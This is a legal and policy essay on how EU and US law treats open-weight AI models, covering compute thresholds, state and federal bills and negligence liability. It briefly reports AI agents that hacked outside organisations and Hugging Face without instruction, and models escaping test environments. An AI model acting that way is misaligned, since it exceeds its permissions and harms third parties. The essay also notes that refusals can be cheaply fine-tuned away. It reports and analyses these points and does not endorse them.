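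The Code requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The required strength depends partly on how the developer releases the model, and the standard is demanding for open weights. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up well against hostile fine-tuning, but researchers have shown this only for biology and in small models. Safeguards added after a model has learned the material are much easier to remove. A developer whose model is acceptable only because it refuses dangerous requests could therefore hardly meet the standard. It would have to show that the model stays within the limit on acceptable risk without those refusals, or withhold the weights. The Code lists initially withholding them as a possible safeguard. However, each signatory sets its own risk limit, which weakens the standard.

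The Code also requires signatories to protect model weights from theft until they publish them. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exception is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one available for free. Each stronger open release therefore lowers the security required of other developers.

The first signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list, so it left out the companies that publish most of the leading open models.

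### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the person making the change can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

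A fine-tuner above the limit has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new one does too, and the fine-tuner takes on all the safety duties.

Hardly anyone will reach the limit. To see how far below it most people are, consider Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier model. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, report that it has 32 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any given token, and that they trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. A standard estimate multiplies these two numbers together and then by six:

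6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

A fine-tuner would have to use more than 10^24 computing operations to become a provider. Removing the model's refusals by training it on 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 10^17 operations, or about one ten-millionth of that amount.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test today and says the test is mainly meant for the future. The test benefits a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, since the hospital doesn't become a provider of a general-purpose model. But because the test measures computing, it also leaves out someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result.

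The duty to consider such changes therefore falls on the original developer, if on anyone. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and removing refusals is among the most foreseeable modifications.

### Three models under the rules

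Suppose a university trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using an estimated 3.6 × 10^22 operations, and publishes it under Apache 2.0. As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video, so the university probably has no duties under this part of the Act. If it later trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, the estimate rises to 2.4 × 10^23. The university may then need a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, but not the technical documentation.

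Even then, the university might not be supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity. When the Commission set its threshold, it said research models from non-commercial groups were not representative of the models the rules should cover, but it would still decide case by case.

**A large model under a permissive licence.** Suppose a company publishes two models under Apache 2.0 at the same price. The company trained the first, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10^24 operations. This model qualifies for the exemption unless the Commission designates it. The company trained the second, which has 100 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it must meet every obligation in the last column of the table for that model.

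An open licence alone does not determine whether a model is exempt. Mistral publishes its Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, according to IntuitionLabs' *Open Weight AI Model Licenses*, but whether each model is exempt also depends on how much computing Mistral used to train it and how capable it is.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost certainly fails the licence test. The licence on the *Kimi-K3* page requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement, and the Commission lists separate commercial licences as an example of terms that disqualify a model. (The requirement that very large products display the model's name is harder to classify, because the guidelines allow licences to require credit to the developer but reject restrictions that depend on the number of users.) So Moonshot must provide technical documentation and information for companies that build on K3,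 and appoint a representative in the EU, as well as meet the copyright policy and training summary requirements.

Whether Moonshot must also meet the safety duties depends on K3's training compute, which has not been confirmed. A commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay from July 2026, puts the number of active parameters at 104 billion. At that size, K3 would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion, as it did for K2, the main training run would come to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just short of the threshold, and later training could easily push the total over it. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, but this depends on a guess about the number of tokens. The Commission could also designate K3 for its capabilities, regardless of its training compute.

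Moonshot has longer to make K2 comply. Willison dates the model's release to July 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to meet the requirements for models supplied before August 2025. The later deadline applies throughout a model's lifecycle, so it seems to cover any later version that Moonshot built on the same training run.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Omnibus didn't postpone any of this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the Omnibus passed,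 explains that the proposed delay concerned high-risk systems and did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the Office now expects developers to have checked which category their models fall into, drafted the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU, so he has seen the process firsthand but has a reason to stress how much work it is.

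On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, which involved OpenAI's agents. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

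The investigation concerns agents from two companies that mainly sell closed models, so it won't test the open-source exemption. But it raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, which matters a great deal for open weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree on this. If the Commission could act only once a model was on the market, it would have its strongest powers over an open model when they were least useful.

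### Can the AI Office check claims and reach foreign developers?

Critics doubt that European officials can verify what developers tell them, and staffing figures partly support this doubt. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

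However, open weights make part of enforcement easier, because the AI Office can download a model and test it without asking anyone for access. The 60 independent experts on its scientific panel can do the same, and can then alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold.

Claims about training are much harder to check. Anyone can count a published model's parameters, but the number of training tokens comes from the developer. The European Commission also allows estimates a 30 per cent margin of error, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took slightly more than 10^25. The AI Office can demand records, but an exempt developer had no duty to prepare the technical documentation. Companies that build on models can now complain to the Commission about breaches of these rules, but they can't complain that an exempt developer failed to give them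 information, because it had no duty to provide it.

The law applies to developers wherever they are based, and it requires foreign developers to have a representative in Europe whom officials can deal with. Qualifying open models are exempt from this requirement. That exemption is strange, because providing a name and address takes little effort compared with safety testing, and publishing the weights doesn't supply that information.

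These rules may be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* predicts that Moonshot will not comply with European rules in practice and that the EU will do nothing about it for now. That was one commentator's guess, made before the Commission had its enforcement powers. Moonshot could lose business by not complying, since it sells access to its models and large European customers may not want a supplier that is breaking the law. A developer with no European customers, staff or assets could ignore a fine. A recall can stop any developer from offering the weights, but it can't retrieve the copies that people already have.

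A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by excluding the EU from its licence. IntuitionLabs reports that the current Hunyuan licence from the Chinese company Tencent excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. If the exclusion is clear, the Commission instead treats a company that puts the model into a European product as the provider. That company must then document a model it didn't train, and may have no way to get the information it needs.

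### The lighter tier for open-source stewards

The AI Act has no special category for a charity or foundation that looks after a free model used by companies, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, has one for ordinary software. That act requires manufacturers to design secure products, assess them before sale and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. People who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no such duties. The "open-source software steward" falls between these two groups. It is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. The association behind Drupal is probably an example.

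A steward must write a security policy, including how its developers should handle flaws, and cooperate with the authorities. If it is involved in developing the software, it must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. It doesn't have to put the software through the assessment required of manufacturers, and the authorities can't fine it. Most of the law's rules apply from December 2027.

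It isn't clear that a file of weights alone counts as a product under this law, but the idea would suit some AI developers. A foundation that maintains a modest open model could reasonably keep a written safety policy, give people an address for reporting faults, and pass serious ones on to the authorities. It can do all this without controlling anyone's copy of the model, and these steps would fill some of the gap that the AI Act's exemption leaves.

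The Cyber Resilience Act's tier for stewards would be too light for the most capable models. Its duties mainly concern flaws found after release, when a developer can do little about a model that gives dangerous help. A company that publishes software as part of its business is also usually a manufacturer under the Act, even if the software is free, so Moonshot and Meta would have a weak claim to be stewards of their own models.

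## How does United States law treat open models?

Unlike the European Union, the United States has no general law on AI models, so developers can't gain an exemption from one by choosing an open licence. Three states have passed laws on the most capable models, whether open or closed. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, one of which reportedly leaves out open models. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let officials stop a release, and much of the argument over those bills began with a California bill that never became law.

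### SB 1047 and the fear of a shutdown duty

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, sponsored SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training, test the model before release, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

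Developers of open models feared the shutdown clause most. It required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and early drafts did not clearly limit this to copies they controlled. Read literally, the clause would have banned publishing the weights of any covered model, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, still raised the problem in *Fortune* in August 2024. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone might delete it.

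They also worried about the clause on derivatives, because early drafts made the original developer responsible for modified versions without saying how much modification would end that responsibility. A developer could have been responsible for a model that someone else had largely retrained.

Wiener amended both clauses. He limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million and 3 × 10^25 computing operations fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result. Another amendment required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which sounded like a promise about the outcome.

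These changes removed the hidden ban but left developers of open models with a substantial duty. Stripping a model of its refusals costs a few hundred dollars, far below the spending limit for fine-tuners, so the original developer still had to consider that someone would do it. In effect, the bill required the kind of test that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss a year later, which was demanding but possible in 2024.

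Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people used a model in risky settings. He did not single out open models.

### The NTIA's advice to monitor

Two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had ordered in 2023. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, and to act if the evidence warranted it.

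This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, when most studies of misuse had not measured how much open models added to the risk. But monitoring works only if officials learn of a dangerous ability before someone releases an open model that has it. Closed models usually reach new abilities first, which gives officials some notice. For hacking, the AI Security Institute estimates that this notice may be only a few months.

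CAISI now does much of the monitoring that the NTIA recommended, but it finished its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 too late to affect Z.ai's decisions to release them.

### Who the state laws cover

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. None of the three laws exempts open models.

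SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, notes that revenue matters in the state laws only for the "large" category. A laboratory that earns nothing from an open model can therefore still be a frontier developer, with fewer duties than a large one.

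California's computing threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's and probably excludes most open models. If Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, as estimated, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly ten times as many as it used for K2. The law therefore probably doesn't cover even the largest Chinese open release. If it did, California might still be unable to enforce it in Beijing.

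SB 53 also almost never covers fine-tuners, because it counts the computing that the developer itself used. It drops SB 1047's concept of a covered derivative. A hospital that adapts a frontier model to write its discharge letters has no duties under the law, and neither does someone who removes the model's safeguards and publishes the result.

### Does publishing weights count as deployment?

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing a model's weights clearly meets that definition. New York's law has much the same wording.

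When a frontier developer deploys a new model, it has to publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators took part, and publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so the law doesn't require a developer to secure weights it has already released.

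The state laws mostly require developers to explain how they handle risk. SB 1047 would have set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, but SB 53 doesn't. A company whose framework permits a risky open release can go ahead if it describes the risk honestly. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may constrain open developers more than closed ones, because anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it and discover that the developer understated the risk.

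New York also requires large developers to register with the state, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This requirement is more sensible than the European approach, which excuses qualifying open developers from naming a representative.

Illinois goes further than the other two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 1047 had included a similar requirement. An annual audit can show whether a company generally keeps its promises, but for an open model the audit's timing matters almost as much as its quality, because the audit may take place months after the company publishes the model's weights.

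### Reporting incidents in copies nobody can see

California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York allows 72 hours. The developer of an open model has no logs from private copies and will often learn of an incident from the news or the victim, so the reporting period may start late or never start. The laws don't require developers to monitor those copies.

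The definition of an incident is narrow too. Suppose the attacker with the modified model steals the hospital's patient records and shuts down its computers for a week. California's category for catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Another category covers unauthorised access to the weights that leads to death or injury, but the attacker downloaded the weights with the developer's permission. So the developer probably has nothing to report, even if it learns everything about the attack.

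It is also unclear whether the reporting duty, which covers only the developer's own models, extends to harm done by a stranger's derivative of one. California's officials will have to settle such questions. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that their choices in applying the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

SB 53 has the state accept incident reports from the public, which partly makes up for what developers can't see. The hospital, its security contractor or the cloud company could file a report without first working out who trained the model. For open models, these reports will probably be more useful than the developer's.

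### The federal review that leaves open models out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the voluntary framework for these reviews on 3 August and discussed it with technology companies the next day.

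Three people familiar with the White House's framework for vetting AI models told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) that it would not apply to open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The framework focuses on the hacking risks of the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Hess (2026) reports that the exemption covers American companies' open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Outsiders therefore can't check how the administration defines an open model, or whether the exemption ends above some level of capability.

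The people who described the exemption gave no official reason for it. Dahlkamp and colleagues mention that open models were less capable than the best American closed ones, and that the administration wanted to manage security risks without losing the technology race to China. Either could support an exemption, since reviewing clearly weaker models would take up scarce testers' time, and a delay could hurt American open developers while their Chinese competitors published freely. The Washington Examiner's defence of the policy also argues that open and closed models need different kinds of checks.

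The argument that open models are less capable supports exempting models below a capability threshold rather than every open model. The argument that oversight would harm competition is stronger, but a voluntary review with a short deadline shouldn't delay anyone much.

The exemption is also strange because nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights. The government asks to see a new model first if a company plans to sell access to it through its own service, but apparently doesn't ask if the company plans to publish the weights. A company publishing weights can still volunteer for a review.

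Other criticism concerns the order as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that it should be strengthened because the country shouldn't accept what AI systems do in high-stakes settings purely on trust. The framework is unpublished and voluntary, so it requires a good deal of trust whether or not it exempts open models.

### Does the White House Accord cover open releases?

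On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*). In December, the task force that oversees the commitments gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do this and to form internal safety teams (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

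These commitments apply to companies rather than particular models. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish weights or have announced plans to, so their auditors could reasonably examine how they decide on open releases, though it isn't clear that the auditors have to. A standard for internal controls might require a company to test a fine-tuned copy before publishing the weights, or it might cover only who can access the company's computers. The standards due in January should make this clearer.

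The list of six also leaves out important publishers of open models. Amazon, which released Ergo two days before the announcement, is not on it, and neither are start-ups such as Thinking Machines or any Chinese developer. Even if the auditors examine every open release by the six, the Accord will cover only a small part of what people download.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law to replace these arrangements. In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill with a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also have overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled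 by the end of the month.

By early December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who tests a model and which tests it must pass.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
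|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | The model must meet federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes |

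The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. A licence for a closed model can be provisional, because the regulator can withdraw it and the developer can then switch off the service. Approval of open weights is effectively permanent, so a cautious official would want more evidence before granting it, and might keep asking for more. A deadline and a right of appeal would reduce that risk and help the law survive a free-speech challenge of the kind that defeated the encryption rules.

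A company that offers a hosted service can refuse customers in a state whose rules it dislikes, but a developer that publishes weights can't keep them out of a single state. Leaving stronger state laws in place therefore lets the strictest state set the terms for an open release, at least for developers with something to lose there. That is a fair argument for one national standard, provided that the standard imposes real requirements.

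### What the FRONTIER Act's text does with weights

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, shows in detail how an American law might deal with published weights. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Trahan and others, but he has not formally joined the revised bill. His office presented the first version as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, which the revised version would no longer do.

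The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment much as SB 53 does, so publishing weights counts as deployment. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A covered developer that offered a hosted service first and published the weights later, as Moonshot and Z.ai do, would therefore have to report both times, and the second report would have to address what strangers could do to the weights.

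The July bill would require a developer with more than 50 million dollars in revenue and at least a billion dollars in AI spending over three years to write a framework, use it to decide whether to release each model, and hire an independent auditor every year. The developer would not need permission to publish. Above 5 billion dollars in revenue and 10 billion in AI spending, licensed verification organisations would also assess whether the developer kept risks to an acceptable level. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended these tiers by saying that not every developer needs the same regulation (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

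The bill counts a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could help open developers, who can cite the benefits to schools, researchers and small companies that would use the model for free. But estimates of such benefits can vary widely, and a company that wanted to release its model would have a strong incentive to choose high ones.

The verification organisations would have the opposite incentive. One could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a correction that the developer failed to make. It can recommend a correction to a closed model after release, but it has to find faults in open weights beforehand, so it would probably be stricter with open models.

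The bill also partly settles what a model should be compared with. Information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a library book, but not an earlier open model, to show that information was already available. This keeps the standard from weakening with each release, but a developer could be restricted over information that anyone can already get from an existing model.

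Other parts of the text fit open models badly. It counts any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, whereas the state laws require an injury. The MIT licence authorises everyone to modify a model, so a developer that uses it would have no modifications to report. If the licence forbids harmful changes, each of the many "uncensored" derivatives on Hugging Face might count as an incident. A developer could therefore reduce its reporting by dropping the restriction, which the sponsors surely didn't intend.

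Responsibility for fine-tuned versions is also less clear than in SB 53. The bill counts the original training run when deciding whether a model is above 10^26 operations, so a lightly modified frontier model is still a frontier model. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained such a model using that much computing. This most naturally means that the fine-tuner must have used that much itself, which would exclude nearly all fine-tuners, but a cautious university might not want to rely on that reading.

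The bill would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That is odd, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power, and a capable distilled model can already fall below the threshold.

### Would the SAFE draft end open-weight release?

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act base their case on the fact that companies currently write their own safety rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no other industry polices itself, and points out that AI models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, says developers should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before a model goes into wide use. Schiff had made a similar case for binding rules in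 September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), recalling that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and calling for independent monitors inside AI companies.

Critics object that the SAFE draft would end open-weight release, much as they did with SB 1047. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft does not ban publishing weights. It requires models to meet safety standards, places government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, and lets the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. These steps all come before release, when testing an open model is most useful. A model that remains harmless after hostile fine-tuning could pass.

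The effect on stronger models depends on what the standards require. If they limit how much dangerous help a model can give once someone has removed its safeguards, they will stop some open releases and allow others. OpenAI's tests suggest that gpt-oss might have passed such a standard in 2025. GLM-5.3 might well have failed one on hacking. But if the standards require a developer to monitor every user or be able to shut down every copy, no open model could pass, and the critics would be right.

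The draft's emergency power to halt dangerous models raises the same problem. If the law required developers to halt copies that people had already downloaded, it would repeat the mistake in the first drafts of SB 1047. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, risks the same mistake. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That duty is workable only if it is limited to systems the developer controls.

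Liability may be a bigger threat to open release than testing. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision seems aimed at cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked the company without being told to. It fits the hospital case less well, because a person deliberately used the model to commit a crime.

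Liability is hard to assign when an AI agent causes damage while someone else is running it. Suppose a logistics company downloads an open model and gives it wide permissions, and the model damages a supplier's computers without being told to. If the original developer is liable, it has to pay for damage that involved permissions it never granted and could not see. Suppose such accidents cost outsiders $40 million a year. A closed developer that earns $2 billion from the model could cover this by raising prices 2 per cent. An open developer that earns $30 million from its own hosted service, while most users run copies elsewhere, would owe more than it earned and would probably stop publishing weights, even though the law still allowed it.

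The law could avoid that result by making the developer liable for faults it could have found before release, and the logistics company liable for the permissions it gave the agent. It could also define when responsibility passes to a fine-tuner, as SB 1047 eventually did. These choices would affect the future of open release more than the power to block a model, which officials might use only rarely.

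The critics' claim therefore overstates what the draft says, but it could come true if Congress writes the standards or the liability clause carelessly. There is still time to prevent that, because most of the draft's requirements would not start until 18 months after it became law. When the sponsors released their outline, Beyer also said they were still asking experts to comment on the wording.

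## Who is liable when a published model is used for harm?

The liability clauses before Congress would add to existing law. In the United States, people who are harmed can sue under tort law, which judges in each state have developed case by case. Tort law covers new technologies even when no statute addresses them. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

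Suppose a stranger strips a published model of its safeguards and republishes it, a cloud company runs that version for paying customers, and one customer uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A woman who has had a stroke waits three hours for a scan and suffers permanent brain damage. She can sue the attacker, but he may be abroad, penniless or impossible to identify, so her lawyers will also consider suing the stranger, the cloud company and the model's developer.

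### What the patient would have to prove

To win a negligence claim against the developer, the patient must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an unofficial but influential summary of American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Publishing a model that is good at breaking into networks seems to create such a risk. But judges sometimes make exceptions for ordinary commerce, and have ruled, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have valid driving licences. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wants a similar exception for base models, with liability only for specific applications. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible, but accepts that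 courts may have to limit the duty, because a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that its developer can't foresee or insure against them all.

A developer breaches the duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. Lawyers often explain this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which it is careless to leave out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

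Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance that it would prevent a harm, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose a set of tests costs $2 million and has a one in fifty chance of preventing attacks that would cost strangers $500 million. *P* × *L* is $10 million, more than *B*, so skipping the tests is careless. *B* is much larger for withholding the weights, because it includes everything that schools, researchers and security teams would lose. The patient would therefore have a better case against a developer that never tested its model than against one that tested it, found a moderate risk and published anyway.

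Showing that hardly anyone tests open models so thoroughly would help the developer's case but wouldn't settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though most of the industry did the same.

Causation is probably the hardest element to prove. The cloud company's logs may show which model the attacker used, though a private copy might have left no record. The patient must also show that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. If the developer skipped a test, she has to show that the test would have led it to change or withhold the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter rules, thinks this requirement will make it hard to hold developers liable.

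Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

The availability of other models makes causation even harder to prove. Suppose attackers succeed in 12 of 100 attempts with the published model and would have succeeded in 8 with the best alternative. Only 4 of every 12 successful attacks, or a third, would have failed without the release, and the patient has to show that the attack on her was more likely than not one of them. If the alternative had succeeded only 1.2 times in 100, the share would be 90 per cent. American courts have sometimes reasoned this way about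 drugs and chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk. A developer could therefore defend itself in court with the same evidence of low marginal risk that it would show a regulator.

The patient's brain damage clearly counts as harm. The hospital's claim may be weaker, even though the attacker targeted it, because negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances and treats purely emotional harm in much the same way. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and suggests that courts widen the duty of care when a model itself does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer.

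### Does it matter that the model was free?

In American negligence law, giving something away is not in itself a defence. Choi (2025) compares free software with donated food and blood in *Tainted Source Code*. He finds that under judge-made law, the charitable nature of a donation does not affect liability, so a charity that carelessly serves poisoned soup can be liable just as a restaurant can. Choi (2026) applies the argument to models in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, and says that excusing open developers would revive charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected institutions such as charitable hospitals from lawsuits.

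Choi's view is unusual. A review of legal scholarship that he cites found no article in favour of including open-source developers in a software liability regime. But most of those writers were presumably discussing what the law should be, and Choi's argument is stronger on what the law already says.

Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who undertakes a service that others need for their protection, "gratuitously or for consideration", may be liable if they perform it carelessly. Publishing weights isn't obviously a service of that kind, but publishing a safety evaluation might be. If a cloud company skipped its own tests because it relied on the developer's careless ones, an injured patient could argue that the developer had taken on the job of protecting people like her. An awkward side effect of the rule is that a developer that promises nothing runs less risk.

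Section 388 requires suppliers of dangerous things to warn users about dangers they are unlikely to notice, and it covers people who give or lend things as well as sellers. It could help someone hurt by a hidden fault in a model, if a court accepts that the section covers downloaded files. It would be of little help to the patient, because a warning would not have stopped an attacker who wanted the dangerous ability. Section 390 is closer to her case, because it covers someone who supplies a thing to a person they have reason to know will probably use it dangerously, such as a man who lends his car to a drunk friend. A developer that publishes weights knows nothing about any particular downloader, but it can be nearly certain that some downloaders are criminals. Courts have usually applied the rule to suppliers who had reason to distrust a specific person, so the patient would need a court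 to extend it.

### When a criminal comes in between

An attacker's free choice doesn't automatically end the developer's legal responsibility, whatever its effect on the developer's moral responsibility. Under Section 449 of the same Restatement, if the likelihood of a crime is what makes someone's conduct negligent, the crime doesn't excuse them. For example, a locksmith who hands out copies of a customer's key can still be liable if a burglar uses one.

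Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case that arose from the 2001 anthrax letters. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. He notes that courts are more willing to recognise such a duty when the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. A claim over a model that helped someone create a virus would therefore be stronger than one over a hospital break-in.

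The comparison with the laboratory is useful but incomplete. The laboratory never wanted outsiders to have its anthrax, whereas a developer that publishes weights deliberately offers them to everyone, including people who would misuse them. But a published model may also benefit millions of people, while nobody benefits from badly guarded anthrax. A court could therefore find that both the laboratory and the developer had a duty, and still decide that the developer had met it.

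### Is a file of weights a product?

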